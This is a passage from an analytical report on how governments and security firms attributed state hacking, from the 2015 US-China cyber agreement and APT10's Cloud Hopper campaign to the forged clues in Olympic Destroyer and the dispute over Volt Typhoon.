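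| Theft over a network | Attempts only, all blocked | Successful break-ins; no business files seen leaving in the ten cases after the agreement |
| Intellectual property or business secrets | Inferred from the victims' industries | Some files on navigation and military technology; otherwise mostly passwords and continued access |
| Intent to help companies compete | Inferred from the victims' industries | Often impossible to judge without seeing how the data is used |

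FireEye was franker than CrowdStrike's post about how hard it is to tell whether a state is behind an intrusion. It wrote that the Chinese hacking scene included government and military teams, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and that their interests could overlap so closely that outsiders could not tell a volunteer's operation from an official one. "China is not a monolith," its intelligence manager Michael Oppenheim told The Christian Science Monitor. The agreement's word "knowingly" makes a breach even harder to establish, because a contractor who steals designs for private profit puts the Chinese government in breach only if officials knew and helped.

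The purpose of a hack is the hardest thing to establish. FireEye said it could usually tell traditional espionage from corporate theft by looking at the targets and the data, but that it often saw groups take things, such as navigational technology, that would serve military and economic ends equally well. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports that FireEye analyst Laura Galante discussed two American companies hacked that year. Both had government contracts, so the hackers may have been looking for military information.

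CrowdStrike's and FireEye's findings are compatible. CrowdStrike found that Chinese groups were still trying to get into commercial companies after the agreement, while FireEye found that such groups were getting in less often than before. FireEye's count would not include an attempt that Falcon stopped at the outset, although a few attempts may have gained a brief foothold, since CrowdStrike said it had seen the commands the hackers used. Fewer than ten active compromises a month among FireEye's customers is also consistent with eleven attempts in three weeks among CrowdStrike's. Alperovitch's remark that the pace had not changed fits FireEye's chart too, because most of the decline had happened before September 2015, and someone comparing that October with that August could easily have seen no difference.

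### Why the intrusions fell

If the decline began before the agreement, the agreement cannot have started it. FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's military and political reforms, the public exposure of Chinese hacking, and pressure from the US government. Kevin Mandia, Mandiant's founder and by then FireEye's chief executive, told Reuters that Mandiant's 2013 report, the indictment of the five officers and the threat of sanctions "all contributed". He had an interest in crediting the report, since his own company had produced it.

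Mandiant named Unit 61398 in February 2013, but the chart shows no lasting fall until the middle of 2014, so exposure by a private company seems to have achieved little by itself. The indictment came in May 2014, almost exactly when the decline began. American officials said in late 2015 that the Chinese military had scaled back its economic espionage after the charges, according to CyberCureMe's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply since mid-2014, researchers say*. Obama did not sign the order allowing sanctions over hacking until April 2015, and reports that his administration was preparing to use it appeared that August and September. The threat of sanctions therefore came too late to start the decline, but its timing fits the second drop before Xi's visit. It probably also explains why China signed. Alperovitch noted that a senior Politburo member, Meng Jianzhu, rushed to Washington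 once word of the sanctions leaked.

Changes inside China fit the dates about as well as the indictment does. Xi had been cracking down since 2012 on officials and soldiers who used state resources for their own ends. He took personal charge of a new leading group on internet security in February 2014, and put the army's cyber forces under a new command at the end of 2015. Officers who had been hacking on the side for paying companies would have had reason to stop. Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had doubted the agreement, combines the two accounts in *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (2016). He argues that American accusations helped Xi by showing him what parts of his own state were doing without permission. If so, the indictment worked more as information than as punishment. John Carlin, the Justice Department official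 in charge of national-security cases, had similarly suggested that not everyone in the Chinese government may have known what everyone else was doing.

Goldsmith's account is plausible, and it explains how charges that never led to a trial could have had an effect, but it is hard to test. Pressure from Washington should have reduced break-ins more in the United States than elsewhere, while a general clean-up in China should have reduced them everywhere. FireEye reported a decline, but its chart combines the United States and the 25 other countries in a single line, so readers cannot compare them.

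The hackers may also have got better at hiding. Segal, who directs the Council on Foreign Relations' programme on digital policy, warned that a lack of evidence did not prove the hacking had stopped, and that Chinese groups might have become stealthier. Carlin described the attacks as fewer but more focused and calculated. No company can rule out greater stealth from its own records, because undetected intrusions do not appear in them. Some evidence suggests, however, that stealth is not the full explanation. CrowdStrike said that the hackers of October 2015 had seen no need to change their usual methods or servers. FireEye described a group that broke into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016. Later figures from CrowdStrike also led a writer for the Council on Foreign Relations to doubt that the Chinese groups had become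 elite hackers.

There is better evidence that some hackers changed targets. One group that FireEye tracked stopped breaking into American organisations after 2014 and turned to victims in Taiwan, India and Japan, though it still used hacked American servers. CrowdStrike told Reuters that it had seen Chinese groups spying on the Russian and Ukrainian militaries, Indian political groups and Mongolia's mining industry. Kurt Baumgartner, a researcher at Kaspersky, reported that the group Mirage, or APT15, appeared to have stopped attacking the American energy sector and moved on to governments and diplomats in Russia and former Soviet republics. According to Segal, Kaspersky recorded a nearly threefold rise in Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries in the first seven months of 2016.

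FireEye and Kaspersky had different customers and saw opposite trends, which is a reason not to treat either company's count as a measure of Chinese hacking in general. The new targets matter as much as the totals for judging compliance. Spying on the Russian army does not break the agreement. Stealing from a Mongolian mining company might, if the purpose was commercial and the agreement protects companies outside the United States, but American officials had little reason to press that case.

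Most likely, the indictment and Xi's reforms started the decline, the threat of sanctions and the coming summit deepened it, and some of the missing activity moved to other countries. The agreement may have helped keep the numbers low afterwards, but FireEye's data cannot show what would have happened without it. The same week FireEye published its report, Segal warned in the first item of his *Cyber Week in Review* (2016) that it "isn't proof" that the deal was working.

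### How American officials used the reports

The Obama administration neither endorsed nor disputed CrowdStrike's findings. A senior official told reporters that the government was aware of the post, would not comment on its conclusions, and would press China to keep all its commitments. Carr thought the post had put the White House in an awkward position with a Chinese government that "may very well be keeping its word". Any diplomatic damage was limited, as the two countries held the first round of their new dialogue that December and a second in June 2016, and China reported in August that the hotline was running.

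Officials made more use of the companies when they reported to Congress. In their February 2016 threat assessment, the American intelligence agencies promised to monitor China's compliance (quoted in Schneier 2016, *The 2016 National Threat Assessment*). They then wrote that private-sector experts had identified "limited ongoing cyber activity from China" but had not verified that the state sponsored it or that anyone had used the stolen data for commercial gain. The agencies thus cited private companies as the public source of evidence, even though the companies had not established the two facts that matter most. They probably did so partly because it revealed nothing about their own intercepts and informants.

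According to *US military cyber head questions Beijing's spying activities* (2016), Admiral Michael Rogers, who headed both the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, told senators in April 2016 that Chinese hackers were still active against American companies. He said the question was whether they were passing what they learned to Chinese industry, and that the "jury is still out" on that.

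FireEye's study appeared two months later. In its coverage, Reuters cited security executives and government advisers as saying that China appeared to be abiding by its pledge. A senior administration official was more cautious, telling Reuters that the government was not yet ready to declare China fully compliant but that the study would factor into its monitoring. Sanger (2016), in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, wrote that intelligence officials largely echoed FireEye's conclusion, and Carlin publicly confirmed that the attacks had declined. This support makes the decline more credible, although the officials published no data of their own and some may have been relying on the same companies.

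In January 2017, the intelligence chiefs told the Senate in *Foreign Cyber Threats to the United States* (Clapper, Lettre and Rogers, 2017) that private-sector experts were still detecting Chinese cyber activity since the agreement, "although at reduced levels" and without confirmation that anyone had used stolen data for commercial gain. The government had thus adopted the companies' finding that activity had declined, but its view of intent had not changed since October 2015. That was its public position when Obama left office two weeks later, before the United States called the agreement broken.

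## How the United States came to call the agreement broken, 2017–2018

China made much the same promise to other countries in late 2015, while American officials were still reserving judgement on its promise to the United States. Segal notes that China signed a similar deal with the United Kingdom a month after the Washington summit. That November the Group of Twenty (G20), whose members include China, the United States, Russia and Brazil, accepted the norm against hacking to steal intellectual property. Australia and China reaffirmed the commitment to each other in 2017, according to the Australian Government's *Attribution of Chinese cyber-enabled commercial intellectual property theft* (2018).

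The wording varied a little. The American text forbids governments to "knowingly support" such theft, while the UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign* summarises the G20 version as a rule that no country should "conduct or support" it. The new versions also made it clearer whose companies the promise protected, because a theft from a British manufacturer would now break a promise China had made to Britain. None of the new versions appointed anyone to check compliance.

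### Cloud Hopper

In April 2017 the accounting and consulting firm PwC and the British defence company BAE Systems published a report on hackers who had been breaking into managed service providers, companies that run other organisations' computer systems remotely. If Tarn Turbines, the invented manufacturer, hired one, the provider's technicians would hold passwords to Tarn's servers and those of many other clients. PwC's *Operation Cloud Hopper* (2017) estimates that a hacker inside one provider could potentially reach thousands of further victims.

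The two firms had been helping victims since late 2016 and could describe the method in detail:

1. The hackers planted malware in a provider's network and stole its administrators' passwords.
2. They used those passwords to enter the networks of clients that interested them, as the provider's own staff would.
3. They packed the files they wanted into compressed archives, often hidden in the Recycle Bin.
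4. They copied the archives back to the provider, or to another victim, and collected them from there.

This activity would be unlikely to trigger a client's defences, because its IT provider connects to its machines every day. The responders could follow individual operators closely. One operator spent more than an hour trying to get malware to connect out from a machine with no internet access, then deleted everything.

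PwC and BAE Systems judged that the hackers were almost certainly APT10, a group that FireEye had named and that CrowdStrike calls Stone Panda. The best evidence came from the servers the hackers used to control their malware. The malware reached these servers through domains that the hackers could point at a new server at any time, and many of the domains had shared the same servers. The analysts traced these overlaps back to domains that FireEye had published in 2014. The malware was weaker evidence because several Chinese groups used the same older programs, though some of the newer ones seemed to be used only by APT10.

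The hackers' working hours pointed to China. PwC found that they registered domains, built malware and operated inside networks mostly during an ordinary working day in Chinese time, with a two-hour midday break. American prosecutors had described the same schedule, including the break, in their 2014 case against Unit 61398. One program, ChChes, did not fit the pattern. PwC suggested that the hackers might have been trying to confuse investigators, or that a developer might have written it as a side project. Taiwan, Singapore and Perth share China's time zone, so working hours could only support other evidence.

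The report gives percentages for its terms of likelihood, which the earlier company reports had not done. "Almost certain" means more than 90%, and "highly likely" means 76 to 90%. PwC judged it "highly likely" that APT10 was based in China, but named no ministry or army unit.

PwC had better evidence of theft than either company in the 2015–2016 debate, because it saw APT10 take large volumes of data from multiple victims. But its evidence of the theft's purpose was no better than theirs. It argued that the victims' industries matched China's Five-Year Plan and "Made in China 2025", a policy that lists ten industries for promotion, from aerospace to medicine. Those lists are so broad that they would cover a large share of the world's big companies, so victims could easily match them regardless of who stole the data or why.

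The report also suggests that publicity may disrupt hacking groups only temporarily. PwC thought it highly likely that APT10 abandoned its main malware, Poison Ivy, because FireEye had described it in 2013. PwC also noted that many analysts attributed a lull among related groups in 2013 and 2014 to Mandiant's report on Unit 61398. By 2016 APT10 was back with new tools and what PwC took to be a much larger staff.

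### The trade investigation

At the end of 2017, opinion was still divided on whether China was complying with the agreement. *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Chua 2017), a master's thesis by an American naval officer, examined data from FireEye and from Hackmageddon, a website that logs publicly reported attacks. Chua concluded that the agreement was not a turning point but had sped up a decline in attacks, and that the data suggested a genuine Chinese effort to comply.

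Three months later the American government published a much harsher view under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States retaliate against foreign practices that it considers unreasonable and a burden on American commerce. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) had opened a Section 301 investigation of China in August 2017. Asia Times reported that hacking was one of four complaints in the USTR's March 2018 findings, which also included pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology.

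The March findings combine private and government evidence. For the years before the agreement, USTR drew on Mandiant's 2013 report and the 2014 indictment. It also cited government information, which no security company could have supplied, that a state-owned Chinese oil company had asked China's intelligence services for material on American competitors. That information bears directly on the hardest part of the promise, the intent to help companies compete. But USTR did not publish the intelligence, so outsiders had to take it on trust.

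Elsewhere the sourcing was vague. USTR announced that unnamed experts had concluded, "based on available information", that Chinese hacking and cyber theft "align with its industrial policy goals". The argument again relied on which industries the victims were in.

President Trump's memorandum ordering tariffs, printed in the Federal Register (2018), adopted the finding that China "conducts and supports" intrusions into American companies' networks and theft from them. It listed military modernisation among the goals that the stolen material served. Theft for that purpose is ordinary espionage, which the 2015 agreement permits, but a trade case had no need to separate it from commercial theft. In the March findings, the United States therefore accused China of commercial hacking without quite finding that it had broken the agreement. The State Department seems to have read them that way,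 since Inside Cybersecurity quotes its position after the report that the United States was still "closely monitoring China's adherence to these commitments".

USTR's November 2018 update concluded that China had not fundamentally changed its practices. Its sources on hacking included CrowdStrike, which in 2015 had advertised its software as a way to check compliance with the agreement. CrowdStrike had ranked China as the most prolific state hacker in the first half of 2018. The ranking was evidence that Chinese groups were active against the company's customers, but it could not show what happened to any files they took.

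### The indictment and the allied statements

On 20 December 2018 American prosecutors announced charges against two alleged members of APT10, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, both worked for a company in Tianjin called Huaying Haitai and "acted in association with" the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security. PwC had not made this link to the state. The prosecutors' list of Zhu's online names includes CVNX, which was also BAE Systems' name for the whole group, so private researchers had probably come across Zhu's persona long before prosecutors identified him.

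The charges cover two campaigns. In the one PwC had described, the group allegedly broke into service providers from 2014 onwards and reached companies in at least 12 countries, including a bank, a biotechnology company and a mining company. In the other, which began in 2006, it allegedly stole hundreds of gigabytes of data from more than 45 technology companies and government bodies, including two NASA centres. The group also allegedly stole personal data on more than 100,000 members of the US Navy. The thefts before September 2015 cannot have broken the agreement, and naval personnel records are a normal target for spies.

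Even the campaign against the providers hit targets of both commercial and intelligence value. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Managed Service Providers and technology companies* (2018) lists Hewlett Packard Enterprise and IBM among the providers, and the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson, the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls and the travel reservation system Sabre among the victims. Ericsson competes with Chinese equipment makers, Huntington Ingalls builds ships for the US Navy, and an intelligence service could use Sabre's bookings to track people around the world.

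The prosecutors' announcement does not mention the 2015 promise, but politicians connected the charges to it the same day. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein quoted the promise and accused China of breaking it. The secretaries of state and homeland security, Pompeo and Nielsen (2018), were more guarded in their *Joint Statement*, as were some allies.

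| Statement | Who was responsible | Whether China kept its word |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenstein | Hackers working "in association with" the Ministry of State Security | The alleged activity "violates the commitment that China made" |
| Pompeo and Nielsen | Actors "associated with" the ministry | The United States "is concerned that this activity violates" the commitments |
| UK government | APT10, acting on the ministry's behalf | "Elements of the Chinese government are not upholding" the bilateral commitments; the campaign is "inconsistent with" the G20 ones |
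| Australian Government | APT10, acting on the ministry's behalf | All countries, including China, should "uphold commitments"; no explicit finding of breach |

Rosenstein's sentence is the plainest official statement that China broke the agreement, though it refers to activity "alleged in this indictment". As evidence of China's motive, he noted that many of the targeted companies were in industries on the "Made in China 2025" list. PwC had made the same argument twenty months earlier. The government may well have had better evidence of motive, but Rosenstein did not present it in the speech.

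The British statement gives fuller reasoning than the others. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, considered APT10 almost certainly responsible for the campaign. It thought it highly likely that the group had an enduring relationship with the ministry, and highly likely that the hackers used their access for commercial espionage. Ministers then "made the judgement" that the ministry was responsible, citing the assessment and "the broader context". The statement separates the officials' estimate from the politicians' decision, which is rare in public attributions. It was also the first in which Britain publicly blamed elements of the Chinese government for a cyber campaign.

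New Zealand also linked APT10 to the Chinese government, according to *Operation Cloudhopper (2017)*, an entry in the casebook of CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre. Segal counted eleven countries that issued statements condemning Chinese cyber espionage, many of them naming APT10, and noted that Washington had not coordinated with allies in this way on its earlier indictments of Chinese hackers.

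Reuters' *China denies economic espionage charges from US, allies* (2018) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "slanderous" and said China had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets. The ministry demanded that the United States drop the charges. *US fabricated cyber espionage charges, Beijing says* (Zhou, 2018) quotes its spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, accusing Washington of "fabricating facts out of thin air". The denial is as broad as Xi's in 2015 and as hard to test. Fox Business' *China calls US arrogant and selfish after hacking indictment* adds that nobody knew where the two accused were and that China has no extradition treaty with the United States, so a trial was unlikely.

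### Did the agreement fail?

Rosenstein said the evidence suggested that China "may not intend to live up to its promises". The dates give this some support. Prosecutors say the campaign against service providers began in 2014, and PwC reports that APT10 grew sharply from early 2016, months after the summit.

Chua's reading that China made a real effort rests on counts of intrusions, which did fall. But such counts would miss a campaign like Cloud Hopper. FireEye's study counted break-ins to individual networks, and a hacker who enters a hundred clients' networks with one provider's valid passwords may be counted as one break-in, or not at all if none of the clients notices. Part of the decline could therefore have been a change of method, though probably not all of it.

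Both readings can also be right, each about a different part of the Chinese state. The officers charged in 2014 belonged to the army. By late 2018, Rosenstein said, the Justice Department had announced three cases in a few months that involved a branch of the Ministry of State Security. Perhaps the army cut back while the ministry carried on. That would look like compliance in the totals, but it would still break the agreement, which makes no allowance for a reduced rate of theft.

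Another possibility is that the trade dispute, more than any new evidence, led the United States to call the agreement broken. The first formal accusation came in March 2018 from a trade agency that was building a case for tariffs, while the State Department was still only monitoring compliance. The dispute probably explains that timing, but it explains less about December, when Britain based its accusation on its own agreement with China and its own agency's assessment. An accusation made at a convenient time can also be true. The evidence of large-scale theft was strong by then, but the public evidence that the thieves meant to help Chinese companies was still mostly inference from their choice of victims.

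### Three years and two months

CrowdStrike published its warning on 19 October 2015. USTR published its findings two years and five months later, in March 2018. Rosenstein accused China of a violation on 20 December 2018, three years and two months after CrowdStrike's warning and twenty months after the Cloud Hopper report.

Weak evidence explains much of the first stretch, since CrowdStrike had shown neither a completed theft nor an order from the state. It explains less of the second. PwC and BAE Systems worked with the NCSC on notifying victims, and the NCSC published advice on defending against the campaign on 3 April 2017, so British officials knew about the hacking from the start. They still needed a link from APT10 to a ministry that they were willing to defend in public. The Americans also needed named defendants and a criminal case, and somebody had to persuade the other governments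 to speak in the same week.

Politics accounted for the rest of the delay. *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, which interviewed officials in a range of countries, argues that blaming a state is a sovereign decision that no major power will hand to a third party. It proposes twelve questions for a government to ask before blaming a state. Most concern the suspect's interests and past behaviour, and security companies' findings appear only near the end, as supporting information. If so, a government can leave a private report unused for years, even when nobody has found fault with it, until it has its own reasons to act.

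None of the December statements mentions the 2015 intrusion attempts against seven CrowdStrike customers, which were the subject of the first warning. No government has publicly ruled on whether those attempts broke the agreement.

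## Forged evidence and rival accusations: the 2018 Olympics attack and Volt Typhoon

In the Cloud Hopper case, PwC could not tell whether APT10 had left a misleading clue on purpose. Ten months after PwC's report, hackers attacked the Winter Olympics with malware that contained a forged clue, and analysts were able to prove the forgery. Governments were also getting better at answering accusations. China simply denied the APT10 charges in 2018, but in 2024 a Chinese state agency and a Chinese security company published technical reports accusing the United States of inventing a Chinese hacking group, Volt Typhoon.

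### The Olympics attack and its suspects

On 9 February 2018, malware hit the computers supporting the opening ceremony of the Winter Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Olympic website went down, which kept spectators from printing their tickets, and reporters at the ceremony lost wireless access. The malware, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, stole passwords, spread through networks using ordinary Windows administration tools, deleted backups and overwrote files.

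Later that month, Cisco Talos, the research team of the American network company Cisco, reviewed the possible culprits. Some of the code resembled the work of Bluenoroff, a branch of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Olympic Destroyer wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, as a Bluenoroff program had done. It also looked for a file called evtchk.txt, and Bluenoroff had used a file called evtchk.bat when it attacked a bank in Bangladesh. But BAE Systems had published both details, so anyone could have imitated them.

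Other code resembled the work of Chinese groups. The security company Intezer Labs found that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a Chinese group. That tool was a variation on Mimikatz, a program that anyone can download. Intezer also found a function for generating encryption keys that only APT10 had used before, and Talos acknowledged that this might be a real mistake by the attackers.

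The malware also resembled NotPetya, a destructive program that had spread around the world in June 2017. Both used code derived from Mimikatz, moved through networks with the same Windows tools and handled stolen passwords in the same way. Olympic Destroyer contained four fragments of a public demonstration of EternalBlue, an exploit that NotPetya had used, but never ran them. Talos could not tell whether the programmer had abandoned a feature or planted the fragments to mislead investigators. It concluded that the evidence did not allow "unambiguous attribution". The American firm Recorded Future also declined to name anyone, because the code had small overlaps with that of many unrelated groups.

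### The forged header

Kaspersky found a much better clue pointing to North Korea. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported that the company had obtained a sample of the malware from a customer, a Pyeongchang ski resort. Kaspersky also had administrator access to an infected server at a local hotel.

When a programmer builds a Windows program with Microsoft's standard tools, those tools add a hidden block of data called the Rich header. It lists which tools made the parts of the file and how many parts each one made. Kaspersky found that the file-wiping component of Olympic Destroyer had exactly the same Rich header as a Bluenoroff program, which suggested that the same people had built both. The analysts spotted the match four days after the attack, but they did not publish a link to Lazarus because it seemed "too good to be true". They then compared the header with the rest of the file:

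1. According to the header, the programmer had used Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming software.
2. The file referred to a Windows component, mscoree.dll, that did not exist when that version came out. Its start-up code was of a kind that only Visual Studio 2010 produces.
3. When the analysts rebuilt the component with Visual Studio 2010, they got a completely different header. It listed 14 parts written in C++, for example, where the suspicious header listed three.

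The makers of Olympic Destroyer must have copied the header from a Bluenoroff file. Kaspersky also found a second version of the component, which someone had uploaded to a malware-scanning service from France on the day of the attack. If its timestamp is right, the attackers built it less than two hours after hitting the Pyeongchang hotels. This version had a genuine header and lacked the original's one-hour delay before shutting a computer down. Kaspersky thought the attackers had been in a hurry and had forgotten to add the forged header.

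This is unusually good evidence because anyone with the files can repeat the comparison without trusting Kaspersky. It removes the best reason to suspect North Korea but does not identify the forger. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* left that question open, but noted that the attackers had used the same privacy service and web host as Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group also known as APT28. This was only a hint, since other customers can buy both services, but Kaspersky is based in Moscow and had little commercial reason to publish it.

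### The charges against Russian officers

In October 2020, two years and eight months after the attack, American prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) connects the attack to the ban on Russian athletes competing under their own flag, which followed a state-sponsored doping programme. John Demers, the official in charge of national-security cases, said the attackers had tried to frame North Korea, according to The Moscow Times. Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks* reported that Britain's NCSC also blamed the GRU, with "high confidence".

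The prosecutors accused two of the officers, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, of developing parts of both NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer. If the prosecutors are right, the resemblance to NotPetya was the real clue, but Talos could not reliably tell it from the decoys. Kaspersky's hint pointed to the right agency but the wrong unit, since Sofacy and Unit 74455 are separate GRU teams.

The Justice Department thanked Talos, Google, Facebook and Twitter for their help, so private evidence probably contributed to the case. Its announcement does not explain how investigators identified the individual officers, and the charges remain accusations. A government that had retaliated in February 2018 based on the code alone could easily have punished the wrong country.

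### Kaspersky and the Equation Group

Three years before the Olympics, Kaspersky exposed a hacking team that most people now believe is American. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) describes the team as the most advanced the company had ever seen, active since 2001 and perhaps since 1996. Kaspersky's analysts found the group's malware on a computer in the Middle East that they called "The Magnet of Threats" because so many spies had infected it.

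Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims in over 30 countries, including governments, energy companies, nuclear researchers and Islamic activists. Because the malware could delete itself, the true number was probably in the tens of thousands. Some of it rewrote the built-in software of hard drives, so it survived even when the owner wiped the disk. People who had attended a scientific conference in Houston received an infected CD-ROM of the proceedings in the post. Kaspersky suspected that someone had intercepted the discs on the way.

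Kaspersky did not name a state, but it published enough evidence for readers to infer one. The group had used two exploits before they appeared in Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, so Kaspersky judged that the group and Stuxnet's developers were either the same or working closely together. The group's programmers had also left code names in their files. The Intercept's *Researchers Find ‘Astonishing’ Malware Linked to NSA Spying* (2015) notes that one of them, GROK, is also the name of a keystroke logger in the NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked. Others, such as STRAITACID, resemble names in the same documents.

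Kaspersky's copy of GROK carries a build date of August 2011, well before Snowden's leaks. A forger could have taken those names from the press and faked the date, but would also have needed access to Stuxnet's exploits before Stuxnet used them. Anonymous former officials told Reuters that the NSA had made the malware, and a former NSA employee called Kaspersky's analysis correct, as The Moscow Times reported. The NSA declined to discuss it.

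The EFF, an American digital-rights group, noted that no other company had published a report on the Equation Group. It argued that antivirus firms may come under pressure to hide malware made by the governments of countries where they do business, so it helps to have firms in many jurisdictions.

But a firm that can see a foreign government's tools also alarms that government. In 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that Kaspersky's software had searched users' computers for terms such as "top secret". Kaspersky denied this, but acknowledged that in 2014 it had obtained source code that it assumed was connected to the NSA's reported loss of files. According to Fortune (2017), the company had found no sign that Russian spies had hacked it. Outsiders could not check that claim, and the access that made Kaspersky useful for monitoring the NSA could plausibly have served Russian intelligence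 too.

### China's accusations against the NSA

In September 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC), a state agency, and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is known for aviation and aerospace research. CVERC's *Volt Typhoon III* (2024) says the investigators analysed the NSA's hacking tools and methods of hiding. It also alleges that the NSA planted back doors in American equipment before delivery, then reached the university's data through Chinese telecoms operators.

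The evidence in CVERC's later reports is less specific. In *US company revises evidence after truth about 'Volt Typhoon' revealed by China* (2024), an article in the Chinese Communist Party-controlled newspaper Global Times, a CVERC engineer alleged that hackers backed by American agencies had attacked China more than 45 million times since May 2023. That is over 100,000 attacks a day, so the figure probably includes automated attempts. The engineer also said that tools found at more than 140 victims "point to" the CIA, NSA and FBI, but the article includes no data on those tools. Mandiant's 2013 report, by comparison, included indicators that outsiders could check.

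China's security ministry has also made accusations itself, announcing in October 2025 that it had proof of an NSA attack on the National Time Service Center, which provides China's standard time. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman complaining that Washington has never responded. American prosecutors linked the security ministry to APT10 in 2018, so it is no more neutral than the NSA would be.

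### Microsoft and Volt Typhoon

On 24 May 2023 Microsoft (2023) reported that a state-sponsored group based in China, which it called Volt Typhoon, had been breaking into American critical infrastructure since mid-2021. The victims included communications, utility, transport and government organisations in the Pacific territory of Guam and elsewhere in the United States. Microsoft judged "with moderate confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published a joint warning the same day.

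The hackers got in through security devices made by Fortinet, stole passwords and logged in with them. They rarely installed malware and worked mostly with tools already present in Windows, a method called living off the land. They sent their traffic through hacked routers in homes and small offices. These methods left little of the evidence that analysts had used to trace Unit 61398 and APT10, such as custom-built back doors and domains that shared servers.

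Microsoft published the commands the hackers typed and the digital fingerprints of 19 files, which could help a network's owner look for the hackers. It did not publish its reasons for naming China. It expressed "moderate confidence" in its assessment of the group's purpose but stated the group's link to the Chinese state as fact.

Even if the attribution to China had been certain, it would not have shown that China broke its 2015 agreement with the United States, which covers theft of business secrets. The UN's non-binding 2015 norms are more relevant because they ask states not to intentionally damage critical infrastructure. But Microsoft had seen spying and long-term access, not damage. Whether preparing for sabotage breaks that norm is a legal question.

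### The Chinese counter-reports

CVERC, Qihoo 360 and a national laboratory published their first reply in April 2024, arguing that Volt Typhoon was really a ransomware gang called Dark Power. Their main evidence was a report on Dark Power by the security company ThreatMon, which listed internet addresses that CVERC partly linked to Volt Typhoon. Global Times reported that China's foreign ministry repeated the claim at a press conference.

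Shared addresses are especially weak evidence about a group that hides behind other people's routers, because criminals may have hacked the same routers.

In July 2024, a second CVERC report alleged a cover-up. ThreatMon had reissued its document without the list, and CVERC cited an anonymous source inside the company who blamed pressure from the US government. The report also suggested a motive, pointing out that the FBI's director had warned publicly about Chinese hackers on 18 April, the day before Section 702 was due to expire. That law lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants.

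The companies whose work CVERC had cited objected within days. John Fokker of Trellix said that CVERC had used Trellix's blog to support a false conclusion, according to The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research*. CVERC had also presented a statement by Mandiant as contradicting the American government. Mandiant had written only that it had not directly observed Volt Typhoon breaking into a particular product, which did not contradict an American agency's warning that the group was exploiting it.

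ThreatMon denied acting under American pressure. In *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*, its technology chief, Gökhan Yüceler, told The Record that the company had removed the addresses because further analysis suggested they might be wrong. CVERC was therefore right that the document had changed. Yüceler's explanation is plausible, but outsiders have only ThreatMon's word to weigh against an anonymous source. Talos had warned in 2018 that a country might one day deny an attack by citing an unwitting company's mistaken findings. If ThreatMon's addresses were wrong, CVERC used the company's findings in this way.

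The third report came out in October 2024. It focused on Marble, a secret American toolkit whose source code CVERC examined. Marble can disguise a program's code and insert text in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Persian or Arabic, apparently to mislead investigators. CVERC also cited secret documents on American surveillance, including summaries of intercepted conversations of French officials from 2004 to 2012. It inferred that Volt Typhoon was a false-flag operation by American agencies.

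The material on Marble is a good reason to distrust foreign-language text in malware. But Volt Typhoon rarely used malware, so Marble could explain little about it. CVERC also published no evidence of the toolkit in any Volt Typhoon break-in. The false-flag theory is hard to reconcile with CVERC's earlier claim that a criminal gang was responsible. CVERC wrote that technical analysis alone was "far from enough" to expose the operation.

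The American security company SentinelOne argued in *China's Influence Ops* that the report had political aims, such as stirring up opposition to Section 702 and pushing Microsoft's products out of Chinese government offices. Those motives are plausible, but they would not make the report's claims false, and SentinelOne competes with both Microsoft and 360.

### What Chinese officials said in Geneva

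The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had acknowledged the infrastructure hacking at a secret meeting in Geneva the previous December. They had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, according to people familiar with the meeting. The passage Schneier quotes in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* is more cautious than the headlines. It describes the Chinese official's remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", though most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* reported the remarks as a confirmation.

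The account is probably the best public evidence of Chinese responsibility that does not come from a security company, but it is one side's reading of a vague remark, passed on anonymously. The difference between the remark and China's public denials makes sense, because a private remark could warn Washington off Taiwan without committing Beijing to anything in public. According to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, the American officials were startled because they were used to hearing their Chinese counterparts blame criminals.

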